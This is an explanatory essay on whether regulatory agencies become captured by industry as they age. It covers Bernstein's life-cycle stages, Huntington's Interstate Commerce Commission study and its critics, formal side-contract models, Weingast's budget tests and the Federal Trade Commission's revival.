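# Do regulatory agencies become captured as they age? The life-cycle theory, its formal model and its remedies

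## What regulatory capture is and why an agency's age might matter

A regulatory agency is a public body that a legislature creates to supervise an industry, for example by capping railway fares, licensing medicines or inspecting banks. Regulatory capture occurs when the agency's decisions come to serve that industry at the expense of the public the agency exists to protect. Scholars have argued for more than seventy years about how common capture is and what causes it.

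In 1955 the American political scientist Marver Bernstein described regulatory commissions as passing through four stages, from zeal in youth to protection of the industry in old age. This is the life-cycle theory. The economist Martimort later gave the idea a mathematical form in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (1999), in which capture grows out of repeated dealings between an interest group and its regulator. If the theory is right, a good founding statute keeps an agency working well for only some years, and governments have reason to put expiry dates on agencies or limit how long regulators serve. Those measures sacrifice experience, with no benefit if the theory is wrong.

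### What counts as capture

People use the word "capture" loosely, especially after disasters. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) proposes a stricter definition, under which the industry's own intent and action must push regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry "consistently or repeatedly". A single bad ruling therefore does not qualify, and neither does a windfall that no firm sought.

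The public interest is hard to define. Any claim of capture implies a view of what the agency would have done otherwise, and Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, pointed out that almost any policy can be described as serving the public. Carpenter, writing in the online publication ProMarket, suggested one workable standard, the purposes written into the statutes that Congress has passed. That standard helps when an agency has drifted from its mandate, but not when the industry got what it wanted in the statute.

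Bribery is one means of capture, and probably a minor one. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) lists five ways in which a firm can influence its regulators, including cash bribes, which it describes as "not common". The others are the hope of a later job with the firm or its lawyers, personal friendships, the firm's willingness to refrain from criticising the agency in public, and pressure through elected politicians who depend on campaign money or on the votes of the firm's employees. Most of these methods are legal, so an agency may be thoroughly captured even if nobody in it could be prosecuted. Bribery can also occur without capture, as when an inspector takes money to pass one unsafe boiler.

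Capture is hard to tell apart from honest agreement. A regulator who grants a railway's request for higher fares may have read the accounts and found that the railway was right. Officials can also come to share the industry's assumptions after years in the company of its people, without any exchange of favours. Carpenter and Moss, following the legal scholar James Kwak, call this cultural capture. Engstrom is sceptical of the concept because it starts to resemble the ordinary competition of ideas. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only where the resulting policy harms the public and the firms set out to change regulators' minds for private gain.

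Requiring intent fits poorly with theories of ageing. When people say that an agency has grown old, much of what they mean is that its views and the industry's have slowly converged over twenty years of meetings, perhaps without anyone planning it. For questions about age, it seems better to ask first whether decisions moved towards the industry at the public's expense, and to treat intent as a separate question about how that happened.

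Inefficiency is also different from capture. An office that takes three years to issue a permit may hurt the applicant as much as anyone. Carpenter writes in ProMarket that finding that a policy's costs exceed its benefits may cast doubt on its wisdom but does not by itself show capture.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new agency and policy, and weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves them positive. Only strong capture makes a case for abolition. They also distinguish two forms of capture, so either more or less regulation can be a symptom. In the older form, which worried mid-twentieth-century writers, the agency protects established firms by keeping newcomers out of the market. In the other, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, the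 agency weakens its rules or stops enforcing them.

### Three parties and a secret

Economists usually analyse capture as a relationship among three parties, the structure Dal Bó (2006) used to organise a review of the field in *Regulatory Capture*. The principal, at the top, is the legislature or government that creates the agency and relies on its reports. The agency is in the middle, and the firm is at the bottom. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, noted that this arrangement is common. For example, a manager relies on a foreman to report on workers, and a restaurant owner relies on a head waiter.

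The principal needs the agency because it lacks the time, staff and expertise to find things out for itself. Laffont and Tirole built their model on this information gap, and a simplified version with invented figures shows why a firm would pay the agency to stay silent. Suppose a railway can run an essential service for either 80 million or 100 million a year, and only the railway knows which. A legislature that cannot risk losing the service has to offer 100 million. If the true cost is 80 million, the railway keeps 20 million. If the agency discovers the true cost and reports it honestly, the payment falls to 80 million and the railway loses its gain, so the railway would pay up to 20 million for the agency's silence. A railway whose true cost is 100 million has no reason to pay because an honest report would not reduce its payment.

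The agency can also safely hide what it finds. In the model, it sometimes finds proof of the firm's costs and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but if it reports nothing, the legislature cannot tell whether the agency found nothing or hid the proof.

Real legislatures can be about as badly informed. Engstrom gives the example of American fraud litigation in which private citizens sue on the government's behalf and the Department of Justice decides which suits to join. These suits recovered about $3 billion in 2011, but until Engstrom assembled the first large dataset of them, even the department's overseers in Congress had no overall picture of its role. This lack of information could make capture easier, but it isn't evidence that capture occurred.

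Laffont and Tirole also assume that the legislature wants what is best for society, which they admit is an oversimplification. If legislators themselves favour the industry, the problem starts with the legislature rather than the agency, and better reports will not fix it.

A bargain over silence is a side contract, a secret or tacit deal in which the firm rewards the regulator for leniency. No court will enforce it. For example, a head waiter might tell the owner that a late colleague arrived on time, counting on the colleague to take the awkward tables in return. Tirole expected most such rewards to take forms other than money, because money leaves evidence. A defence contractor that hires a friendly official can say it chose the official for talent.

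Tirole's main explanation for why the two sides would keep their word is that they will meet again. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, reached the same condition in a model of regulators who hope for industry jobs: the firm's promise is credible only if the two sides deal with each other repeatedly and the firm is patient enough. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit received next period. Someone who values $100 next year the same as $90 today has a discount factor of 0.9.

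A patient firm has more reason to return a regulator's favour. Suppose returning it would cost the firm 5, and reneging would lose it leniency worth 1 in every later year. With a discount factor *d*, which is higher for more patient firms, that future leniency is worth *d*/(1 − *d*) today. If *d* is 0.9, it is worth 9 and the firm returns the favour, but if *d* is 0.5, it is worth only 1 and the firm reneges. A deal is self-enforcing when both sides keep it because they would lose more by breaking it than they would gain.

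That calculation doesn't depend on the agency's age. If the future looks the same in year 30 as in year 1, a patient firm and a patient regulator can strike their bargain in the agency's first week. Repeated dealings can explain capture, but they can explain why capture grows as an agency ages only if something changes over time, such as what each side knows about the other.

### What changes as an agency gets older

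At least four things can happen as an agency ages: the public stops paying attention to it, its staff and the firms they regulate get to know each other, its rules accumulate, and the industry turns into a different one. People who say that agencies "age" often mean several of these changes at once.

Legislatures often create agencies in response to a scandal. Public attention then fades, while the industry stays interested. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* connects this to the political scientist Elmer Schattschneider's argument that the less the public involves itself in a policy, the more corporate interests shape it. If fading attention is the cause, though, an agency's age is only a stand-in for it, since an event such as an oil spill can suddenly renew public attention to an old agency. A sunset clause, which ends an agency or a law on a set date unless the legislature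 renews it, is meant to bring legislators' attention back on a schedule.

**Acquaintance** is the only one of these changes that is repeated interaction in the formal sense, meaning that the same parties deal with each other repeatedly and can reward or punish each other's past behaviour. Tirole argued that hidden bargains become easier to enforce the longer such a relationship lasts. He interpreted several institutions as defences against this, including outside consultants, anonymous journal referees and the movement of French civil servants between organisations. But long relationships also give supervisors more information about the people they supervise, so breaking up the relationships loses information. Replacing people does not always end the bargain, either. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, each regulator serves briefly, but the bargain survives because every new regulator can see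 which predecessors the firm hired.

It is unclear whether rules make capture more or less likely. The economist Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large American textile firms stopped pressing for changes to the federal limits on cotton dust once they had met them. He inferred that the cost of compliance now kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits might have lasted through inertia, because American institutions make any change difficult, or because the public supported them. Rules can also work against capture. In Tirole's account, organisations adopt impersonal rules because a supervisor without discretion has little to trade. Engstrom worries more about individual decisions on whether to prosecute, which few outsiders see, than about rulemaking, where American law requires public notice and comment.

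Small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member has more at stake, a point Laffont and Tirole trace to the economist Mancur Olson. If an industry shrinks from fifty firms to four while its regulator ages, it will probably become better at lobbying, and the agency may give in. But a new agency facing the same four firms would be under the same pressure. New technology or competitors could also divide the industry and weaken its lobbying.

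### What a life-cycle claim has to predict

To be testable, a claim that agencies age into capture has to commit itself on three points before anyone looks at the record.

A claim of capture requires that decisions move towards the industry, not just that they change. It should also specify whether to expect protective rules or weak enforcement, because capture can take either form and any outcome would otherwise fit the claim. As Carpenter and Moss recall, the economist Roger Noll warned that because all regulation redistributes income, a search for winners is almost certain to find some.

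The life-cycle theory also needs a cause tied to age. An agency may become more lenient in its thirtieth year because a hostile president appointed its leaders, which would have affected a five-year-old agency too. Comparing old and young agencies that regulate similar firms under the same government helps separate the effect of age from that of politics. If both become more lenient together, age does not explain the change.

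The last requirement is that ageing agencies rarely or never recover on their own. A new statute or a reorganisation may revive an old agency without contradicting the theory, which allows for outside rescue. But if agencies regularly recover their vigour without a new statute or reorganisation, after a change of chairman or a shift in political mood, their vigour depends on politics rather than on a life cycle.

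A single observation of an agency can't show whether it became captured as it aged. A sixty-year-old agency that reliably protects the firms it regulates may have begun as a vigorous regulator and decayed, or it may equally have served those firms from its first day, as George Stigler's economic theory of regulation would predict. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, quote his claim that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and designed mainly for its benefit. Stigler thought that an observer could deduce a law's true purpose from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss reject this inference, partly because effects may be accidental and partly because they are weak evidence of origins. Distinguishing an agency that decayed from one that served industry from the start requires at least two observations of the same agency, one early and one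 late, judged by the same standard.

A forecast of capture is not enough to show that it happened. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon to be US attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the young federal railroad commission alone because it would increasingly share the railroads' views as it aged. Scholars have since cited the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one observer, who may have had a stake in the matter, expected to happen.

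## 1887 to 1955: the railroad commission and Bernstein's four stages

The commission that Olney told his client to leave alone was the Interstate Commerce Commission, the country's first national regulatory commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads. By the early 1950s it was in trouble. Samuel Huntington, then a junior political scientist at Harvard, argued in *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952) that the Commission was wasting away because it had tied itself to the railroads ("marasmus" is a medical term for gradual wasting). Bernstein's book on regulatory commissions followed three years later. Both men saw regulators depending on the industries they regulated, but Huntington blamed a failure to adapt when transport changed, while Bernstein described a cycle that commissions in general tend to go through.

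### From farmers and shippers to the railroads

Farmers led the push for the first state laws against the railroads, which overcharged them and gave other customers better terms. In 1886 the Supreme Court struck down the states' attempts at regulation. The next year, under pressure from farmers and businesses that shipped goods by rail, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission. President Cleveland appointed prominent people to it, but the railroads and the courts severely hampered the Commission for its first two decades.

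Farmers and shippers, backed by President Theodore Roosevelt, then won the Hepburn Act of 1906, which enlarged the Commission and let it set maximum future rates. In 1911 the Commission refused the railroads' first general request for higher rates, and over the next few years refused further requests or granted a small part of them. Wholesale prices began to climb steeply in 1916, but the railroads got no substantial relief until March 1918. Huntington considered the decade after 1906 the peak of the Commission's power and prestige while it relied on public support.

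After the First World War, the Commission lost its old allies. It had already stopped the worst discrimination, so shippers had less reason to stay active. As cities grew, farmers lost political influence. Presidents Harding and Coolidge had little interest in restraining business, and the railroads had decided to live with regulation, much as Olney had recommended. Congress also changed course with the Transportation Act of 1920, which required the Commission to set rates that would give the railroad industry as a whole a fair return on the value of its capital. From then on, the Commission looked more and more to railroad managers for political support.

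In Huntington's theory, the Commission's change of allies from farmers and shippers to the railroads was a successful adaptation. An agency needs allies to defend its budget, its legal powers and its existence, so it stays healthy only while its political supporters outweigh its opponents. In 1920 farmers and shippers could no longer provide enough support, but the railroads could, and they sustained the Commission until the Second World War. As trucks and aircraft took business from the railroads, the railroads' political influence shrank along with their share of traffic. The Commission failed to change allies again.

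Age plays no causal part in Huntington's account. An agency of any age that clung to a shrinking ally would waste away unless it found new allies in time. The theory also implies, uncomfortably, that an agency can stay politically healthy by letting a powerful industry capture it. Huntington accepted that political health and good conduct were separate, and wrote in 1953 that explaining how an agency keeps its support does not justify what it does to keep it.

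### What the railroads gave and what they received

The railroads praised the Commission lavishly. A committee of their trade association called it "eminently qualified" to handle transport, and the journal *Railway Age* wrote that it collaborated with the industry, whereas other regulators faced distrust. Huntington found only one railroad spokesman, Robert R. Young, who criticised it regularly. This praise is weak evidence of capture, because the railroads might also have praised a fair regulator.

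The railroads' lobbying is more informative. In 1950 the president proposed to concentrate administrative authority at six commissions, including the Interstate Commerce Commission, in chairmen he would choose. Railroad witnesses and their associates dominated the Senate hearings, and the Senate rejected the plan for the Interstate Commerce Commission by 66 votes to 13. Huntington wrote that railroad support had saved it from a reorganisation that the five other commissions underwent. His own footnote weakens the contrast a little by reporting that the Senate also rejected the plan for the Federal Communications Commission that day, with 50 votes, one more than needed.

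The railroads also wanted the Commission to have more power, particularly over their competitors. In 1932 the Commission observed that almost nobody was asking it to protect shippers from high trucking charges. The demand for regulation came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted minimum charges to stop truckers from undercutting them. The Commission still endorsed regulation that year. Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act in 1935 over the opposition of the main farm organisations and most industrial shippers, and in 1940 it put barges and coastal shipping under the Commission after a similar fight. This is some of Huntington's best evidence, because minimum charges seldom benefit customers.

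Huntington's evidence on railroad rates needs careful interpretation. From 1924 to 1929 the Commission held freight rates at about 165% of their 1913 level, although wholesale prices had fallen back to about 140%. By 1932 wholesale prices had dropped more than 30% below their 1929 level, while freight rates had risen slightly. Huntington called the gap the price of railroad support. But, as he acknowledged, regulated prices normally lag behind sudden changes in other prices. Some gap would therefore have opened in a slump even under a neutral regulator.

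Comparing the Commission's responses to two periods of inflation avoids that difficulty. It resisted rate increases in 1916 and 1917 while prices soared. When prices soared again after 1946, it approved ten general increases, which by September 1951 had raised basic freight rates by 67.6%. The Commission treated the railroads much more generously the second time, but partly because the law had changed. In 1920 Congress had told it to look after the railroads' earnings.

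The treatment of barges is harder to excuse in that way, because in 1940 Congress had also demanded "fair and impartial regulation" of every form of transport the Commission supervised. Barge operators waited thirteen years for a decision on their main complaint about joint rail and barge rates. The Commission also let railroads charge more for carrying grain east from Chicago if the grain had arrived by barge, until the Supreme Court overruled it in 1947.

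Huntington offered separate evidence that the Commission was in decline. Its appropriations had risen only slightly, from $10.5 million in the 1947 fiscal year to $11.4 million in 1950, and its staff had fallen from about 2,280 to 2,160. The Supreme Court was also upholding it less often, in about 93% of cases between 1936 and 1940, 82% in the next five years and 74% between 1946 and 1950.

Those court figures are weak evidence about capture. By 1936 the Commission had relied on the railroads for more than a decade, and it was still winning nearly every case. If the later defeats reflected its closeness to the industry, they came very late. They fit Huntington's theory better when read as a sign that the Commission's standing was falling, though the Court had also changed. For example, its membership turned over between two rulings on the Chicago grain rates, and only the second went against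 the Commission.

### The replies

In November 1953 the *Yale Law Journal* printed an exchange between Huntington and two critics. One was Charles Morgan, the chief carrier research analyst in the Commission's economics bureau, who wrote in a personal capacity. In *The ICC Re-Examined*, Huntington defended his evidence against Morgan point by point but conceded some of it.

Morgan argued that Huntington had counted every rate increase as a favour to the railroads without asking whether they needed the money. Shippers want low rates, but they also want trains that run, which the worn-out railroads of 1920 could not supply. Morgan also pointed to decisions against the railroads. The Commission cut rates by 10% in 1922, refused the western railroads an increase in 1926 and granted only a comparatively small part of what the industry asked for in 1931. In the later 1920s it tried to give farmers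 lower rates, but the Supreme Court largely stopped it. Morgan also said that Huntington's freight-rate index did not separate changes in rates from changes in the kinds of goods that railroads carried. Huntington called this criticism "quite valid", but thought the index good enough to show the change after 1920.

Huntington's main defence was that he had described whom the decisions helped, without judging whether they were wise. That does not prove capture, because it does not show that the public was harmed. Nor did he stay neutral, since he wanted Congress to abolish the Commission as an independent body, which he thought had failed the public.

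Some of Morgan's counter-evidence was weaker than he thought. A 1948 law let carriers set rates jointly, free from antitrust prosecution, if the Commission approved their agreements. Huntington claimed that the Commission had approved all the major ones. Morgan replied that it had approved only six of the 29 agreements it had dealt with by June 1953 as submitted. But it had approved another sixteen with conditions, so at least three-quarters were approved in some form.

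Morgan's argument about the budget was stronger. Huntington had new figures showing that the Commission's general funds, excluding pay rises and overtime, fell from $7.9 million in fiscal 1940 to $6.6 million in fiscal 1953, while its staff shrank by a third. He took this as proof that Congress had lost sympathy with the Commission. Morgan compared it with five other regulatory agencies, all of them younger. Congress was cutting budgets across the government, and in only one of the nine years from 1946 to 1954 did the Commission's initial appropriation fall further short of the president's request than those of the other five. If younger agencies suffered as much from the same Congress, the Commission's age and its ties to the railroads don't explain the cuts.

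Morgan reported that the Commission had won 89% and 81% of the court cases in its last two annual reports. He did not claim a recovery, noting that victories and defeats tend to come in bunches. That is a reason to treat the 74% figure with caution too.

### Would a government department have done better?

Huntington's remedy was to end the Commission's independence. He reasoned that Congress makes a commission independent so that it can be impartial, and that one dependent on a single industry no longer has a claim to independence. He proposed three new commissions, for rail, water and road transport, inside the Department of Commerce. The Secretary of Commerce would set general policy but could not dismiss commissioners or dictate the result of a case.

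Huntington wanted this division because he thought the Commission had avoided one kind of bad influence but exposed itself to another in doing so. He found nothing resembling scandal in its decisions on individual cases, but its general policies had served one industry, and no elected official was responsible for them.

The other critic, C. Dickerman Williams, had been general counsel of the Department of Commerce and doubted that it would resist the railroads any better than the Commission. The department was close to business and already promoted aviation and shipping. Williams cited a newspaper report from May 1953 that the Secretary of Commerce favoured a bill to speed up railroad rate increases and the Commission opposed it. He argued that, by Huntington's own logic, the department now looked more dependent on the railroads than the Commission did. He also thought that a secretary who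 could issue binding policies would in effect control the cases, and that policy would change abruptly with each new appointment. He preferred closer attention from Congress.

Williams conceded the central point about isolation, that an agency inside a cabinet department would have less need for support from the railroads or any other interest because it has direct access to the president. But a president might not use that access on the public's behalf. The Commission was at least as independent in 1911, when it was refusing rate increases, as in 1930. By then it had lost the support of sympathetic presidents, farmers and shippers. Under Harding, a place in a cabinet department might have made it friendlier to the railroads sooner.

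### Bernstein's four stages

Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) extended the argument from one commission to the federal government's independent regulatory commissions as a class. He proposed a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Zellner's economics dissertation, *The Behavior of Regulatory Commissions* (1974), gives a careful account of this cycle.

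Gestation begins before the agency exists, when organised groups start pressing for a law against some abuse. The law they eventually get usually gives the agency an unclear mandate, so the first commissioners have to work out what the agency is for. Because they do not know whether the courts will uphold their decisions, they protect themselves by adopting strict, court-like procedures. They face little pressure to define specific goals. The caution and formality that people associate with old agencies may therefore date from an agency's first months.

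In its youth the commission has what Bernstein called "an aggressive, crusading spirit". The public is still watching, and the commissioners want its respect. They open investigations without waiting for complaints, and they experiment with new ways of regulating.

Maturity sets in as the public forgets why it wanted the commission. Without public interest, the commission struggles to keep its appropriations from the legislature unless the industry helps, so its survival comes to depend on the firms it regulates. Expanding its budget or powers is even harder. Commissioners spend less effort on reform and more on defending themselves before appropriations committees. The commission's procedures and its management of the industry become routine.

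In old age the commission mainly preserves the industry as it is. A backlog builds up, and budget cuts prevent the commission from hiring the staff to clear it. Zellner doesn't say how long any stage lasts, and in his account old age can continue indefinitely. It ends if the legislature replaces the agency or, more probably, passes a law extending its jurisdiction to some newly discovered evil. The law brings a bigger budget and perhaps a new division, and the agency recovers its energy before starting to age again.

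This possibility of renewal is the main exception to the decline, and scholars have disagreed about how far the theory allows for it. Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, read the life cycle as a one-way process that ends with only the industry benefiting. On that reading, even a recovery brought about by a new law counts against the theory.

Bernstein objected that independence left commissions short of political allies, the same problem Huntington had described. Supporters of independent commissions hoped to take regulation out of politics. In *The Regulatory Process* (1961), Bernstein replied that regulation was political whatever its legal form, and that a programme needed political leaders to protect its integrity. Presidents, however, had given commission appointments a relatively low priority. A mature commission that the public has forgotten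 and the president neglects has few allies left apart from the industry.

### Mechanisms and metaphors

Weingast described the mechanism behind an agency's move from youth to maturity in terms of political rewards. While a reform movement is active, politicians gain votes by supporting strict regulation. When it fades, the industry is the only group still rewarding them, so they let it get what it wants from the agency. Researchers can check each step against evidence from elections, committee hearings and budgets. But nothing determines how quickly a movement fades, so the mechanism is only loosely tied to the agency's age.

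The decline from maturity to old age is harder to explain. If the industry helps a mature commission win its appropriations, why would the commission later run short of money? Huntington's explanation for the railroad commission was that the railroads had lost influence. They apparently still wanted it to have funds. "No horse is able to do twice the work on half the feed," *Railway Age* complained in June 1952. But this explanation applies only when the industry loses influence, and a commission allied with a growing industry could stay well funded and captured for a very long time. Bernstein's old-age stage needs another reason for the shortage, perhaps that firms satisfied with the status quo see little use in a larger regulator.

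Once an agency is short of money, its decline can become self-reinforcing. A management survey for a Senate committee, published by 1953, found that 65% of the railroad commission's 1,019 middle-ranking and senior staff were at least fifty years old. Of the 280 key people aged sixty or more, 93% were already eligible to retire. The commission complained that it could not recruit and train successors. In this respect it was ageing, but a well-funded agency just as old could have hired younger people.

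The rest of Bernstein's theory is closer to metaphor. Contemporaries enjoyed the biological language, and one senator recommended an "injection of hormones" for the Commission. But living things age through internal processes and in a fixed order, and the railroad commission did not follow that order. It was weak for its first nineteen years and most vigorous in the decade after that, so the stage Bernstein called youth came late.

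A new statute seems to revive an agency when a new public movement is behind it, and to do much less when the regulated industry is its sponsor. A defender of the life-cycle theory could say that the Hepburn Act of 1906 started a new cycle for the Commission. The laws of 1935 and 1940 extended its jurisdiction to whole new industries, but according to Huntington they produced no new crusade, and the Commission used its powers over trucks and barges largely to the railroads' advantage. The likely reason for the difference is that farmers and shippers had fought for the Hepburn Act, whereas the railroads led the campaigns of the 1930s.

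Some of the apparent decay may reflect reformers' disappointment. American Heritage's *The Regulatory Agencies* suggests that agencies often seemed to fail because their sponsors had expected too much of them. An agency that performs steadily will seem to have declined if people later judge it by the promises made when it was created.

### Bernstein's doubts about the evidence

In a 1961 article, six years after his own book had added to the literature on regulation, Bernstein complained that writers in the field had "freely generalized" that industries were good at capturing their regulators. He wrote that the idea had gained credence partly through repetition, but that scholars had rarely published in-depth studies of how a regulated industry affected a particular agency.

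He saw why such studies were difficult. An industry's condition depends on much besides its regulator, so the regulator's effect is hard to isolate. Statutes are often vaguest about their goals in the most controversial fields, which leaves researchers without a clear standard for judging the result. Several agencies may also affect the same firms, so judging how the railroad commission had treated truckers, for instance, would require examining other agencies that dealt with trucking.

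Bernstein had begun comparing seven federal programmes, ranging from truck regulation and the registration of securities to the licensing of vaccines and nuclear reactors. The comparison made him doubt that independent commissions formed a natural class. He thought their differences in policy and political setting probably mattered more than their common structure. The securities programme had been politically stable for at least twenty years, while one part of the railroad commission's trucking programme had drawn the commission into congressional farm politics. He thought it more useful to compare the securities programme with vaccine licensing, which a government department ran. If he was right, there was little reason to expect all commissions to share a single life cycle.

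The vaccine programme also suggests that close cooperation between a regulator and its industry need not be a sign of capture. Officials worked closely with manufacturers, and the programme had produced little or no litigation. Bernstein attributed this to a shared interest, since no firm wants to sell an unsafe vaccine. Officials who set minimum charges for truckers at the railroads' request may look just as cooperative to an outsider.

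Bernstein ended with hypotheses for others to test, including seven conditions under which regulation should work better. Three of these were political leadership on the programme's behalf, some competition within the industry, and licences not so valuable that firms will fight ferociously over them. He did not list an agency's youth. The condition most clearly linked to time was that the goals in the statute should have acquired an accepted meaning, which an older agency has had longer to achieve.

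## 1955 to 1978: rival explanations and the first tests

When Bernstein published his four stages, political scientists had nothing like a consensus on regulation, as McCraw noted in *Regulation in America* (1975). Over the next two decades, other writers offered competing accounts. Most could explain why an old agency would protect its industry, but they differed on what such an agency had been like when young and whether it could recover.

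### Rigid with age, or friendly from the start

In *Inside Bureaucracy*, Downs (1967) set out a general theory of how bureaus make decisions and expected them to become more rigid as they aged. According to the reading notes in adambrown.info's *Downs*, climbers are officials who care most about power, income and prestige, conservers care most about convenience and security, and zealots care most about a narrow policy. A young, growing bureau has plenty to offer climbers and zealots. When growth slows, climbers leave or settle down, and conservers gradually take over.

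A bureau full of conservers resists change whichever side the existing rules favour, so it can be rigid without being captured. If its rules were strict when it stopped growing, it may go on applying them for decades despite the industry's objections.

Downs also wrote that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die". According to *Political Learning from Rare Events*, a later paper on why politicians close agencies, this became conventional wisdom without a proper test. If it is true, the effect of survival could be mistaken for an effect of ageing. For example, if agencies with powerful allies in industry last longer than others, the oldest agencies would be unusually friendly to industry even if none of them had changed since it was founded.

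Other writers denied that agencies declined, arguing that they served their industries from the start and continued to do so. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in the 1960s that big business had wanted federal regulation, and in 1971 Stigler gave economists a theory of why firms would seek it. Weingast called this the cartel-by-design thesis. A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high. Such agreements tend to collapse because each member can gain by undercutting the others, but a government commission can forbid undercutting and keep newcomers out.

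Virginia had a regulator of roughly this kind as early as 1816. Zellner describes how the state's Board of Public Works advised on railroad rates to maximise the railroads' profits, because the state had invested in them and wanted dividends. The example also shows that a legislature can have its own reasons for wanting a friendly regulator, since no cartel had designed the board.

The evidence that the federal railroad commission was designed to serve the railroads was weaker than supporters of that view thought. Stigler showed that the commission had protected railroads from truckers in the 1920s and 1930s. Weingast replied that this was the wrong period to study. By then the commission was more than thirty years old, so its behaviour fitted Bernstein's theory that agencies are captured as they age just as well.

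The economists Spann and Erickson studied the right period, 1887 to 1893. They found that rates fell on short routes, where railroads had exploited local monopolies, but rose on long ones, and that railroads and their customers were worse off overall. They inferred that the general public could not have been behind the law, but nobody had claimed that all consumers were. Farmers and merchants who shipped over short distances had fought for the law, and on these figures they gained from it. McCraw also cites a study of New York in which railroad men supported regulation somewhat reluctantly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they designed it.

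William Jordan's study of airlines came closer to supporting the life-cycle theory, although he drew a different conclusion from it. He compared fares on regulated and unregulated routes, found the regulated ones higher, and concluded that the Civil Aeronautics Board protected producers. Weingast noticed that the gap had been negligible in the late 1940s and appeared only a decade later. These two observations of the same agency, made by the same standard, show a worse result for passengers at the later date, but they do not show that the board's age caused the change.

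### A public that stays, leaves or comes back

Bernstein had suggested that decay begins when the groups that demanded regulation disappear. Sabatier (1975), in *Social movements and regulatory agencies*, considered what happens if some of them remain. He used case studies to examine when an agency tries to build a public constituency, and when that constituency can keep monitoring the agency after most people have lost interest. If organised supporters can prevent decay, two agencies of the same age may behave quite differently because only one has them.

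Weingast turned his account of fading political rewards into a formal model of a legislature, which he called the political-cycles model. In the model, some members represent districts dominated by regulated firms, some represent consumers, and some represent a mixture. Supporters of a new agency need a majority of the relevant committee and then of the whole legislature, so their movement must be strong in many districts. Once the agency exists, the committee can steer it without going back to the full legislature.

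The movement is unlikely to last. Keeping track of regulation takes effort, a single vote rarely matters, and voters in each district can leave the work to voters elsewhere. The agency's first successes may also make the problem look solved. Policy changes more slowly than public opinion because the legislators who care most about an issue tend to join the committee that handles it and are the last to give up.

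Once the movement has gone, even a legislator from a consumer district has a reason to help the industry. Neither enforcing the law nor abolishing the agency wins that legislator any votes, but a colleague whose district has a regulated factory will offer a favour on another committee in exchange for leniency. The legislator gains from the trade if the favour is worth any votes at all.

The same trades explain why the legislature keeps the agency. To use invented figures, a committee member whose district is full of regulated firms might lose 10 votes under full enforcement, but only 3 if the agency is lenient with local firms. If the member also collects favours worth 5 votes by arranging leniency for colleagues' firms, the member gains 2 votes overall, compared with none if the agency were abolished.

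The process can also reverse. If voters become angry about the industry again, legislators gain by demanding enforcement, and the agency becomes stricter whatever its age. The model does not predict when this will happen. Weingast accepted that the formation of mass movements remained partly unexplained, so some agencies might never revive.

### Whom the budget is meant to serve

Weingast tested the theories by looking at how Congress divided agencies' budgets. American courts will uphold an agency's decision if "substantial evidence" supports it, even if stronger evidence points the other way. A firm that wants a higher price brings its own evidence, but unorganised consumers don't, so an agency that wants to rule in their favour has to do the research itself. Congress can therefore make an agency dependent on organised groups by giving it little money for analysis. Enforcement spending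 is a weaker test because a cartel needs enforcement too.

This gave him a different prediction for each theory. If Congress designs agencies for industry, money for analysis should always grow more slowly than the rest of the budget. If agencies become captured as they age, this money should be adequate at first and then steadily decline. If Congress responds to whichever groups are politically active, the money should grow quickly while a mass movement is pressing for regulation.

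For each agency, the table gives the average annual increase in the budget line closest to analysis, taken from Weingast's study. The nuclear regulators were the Atomic Energy Commission and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

| Agency and fiscal years | Budget line | Increase requested | Increase Congress approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission, 1966–70 | Antitrust | 2% | 2% |
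| Federal Trade Commission, 1972–76 | Antitrust | 16% | 27% |
| Food and Drug Administration, 1958–62 | Medical evaluation | 19% | 20% |
| Food and Drug Administration, 1963–67 | Medical evaluation | 68% | 69% |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission, 1974–76 | Hazard analysis and remedy | 44% | 1% |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration, 1972–76 | Standards development | 5% | 28% |
| Nuclear regulators, 1972–76 | Standards development | 57% | 41% |

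He judged that his own model fitted best in every case except the Food and Drug Administration, but called the results preliminary. The five cases vary widely in how well they support that judgement.

### The revival of the Federal Trade Commission

The best case for reversal is the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress created in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition. By the 1960s its antitrust work dealt with matters such as a monopoly in bull semen and weak competition among gift shops in the Virgin Islands. It devoted a growing share of its effort to fur and textile labelling. Its largest effect on the economy came through the Robinson-Patman Act, a 1936 law meant to protect small firms from large competitors, which hurt consumers by reducing competition.

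In 1969 two reports criticised almost everything the commission did. Investigators working with the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader wrote one, and the American Bar Association wrote the other at President Nixon's request. Nixon then appointed a series of activist chairmen, who reorganised the commission. It brought monopoly cases against eight oil refiners and the four largest makers of breakfast cereal, and told major industries to produce evidence for their advertising claims. It also largely stopped accepting firms' promises of voluntary compliance, going from 511 in 1969 to one in 1974.

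The budget changed in the same direction. Antitrust's share fell from 48% in 1965 to 32% in 1970. After a change in the budget categories, it rose from 23% in 1972 to 37% in 1976. Fur and textile labelling shrank from 11% of the commission's resources in 1969 to less than 1% in 1975. Congress also gave antitrust more than the amount requested, so legislators did more than go along with the new chairmen.

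The commission, now nearly sixty years old, was behaving much like the crusading young agencies Bernstein described. Two damaging reports and a growing consumer movement determined when it recovered, and they could have come ten years earlier or later. A defender of the life-cycle theory could say that outsiders rescued the commission, but then age explains less of what happened to it.

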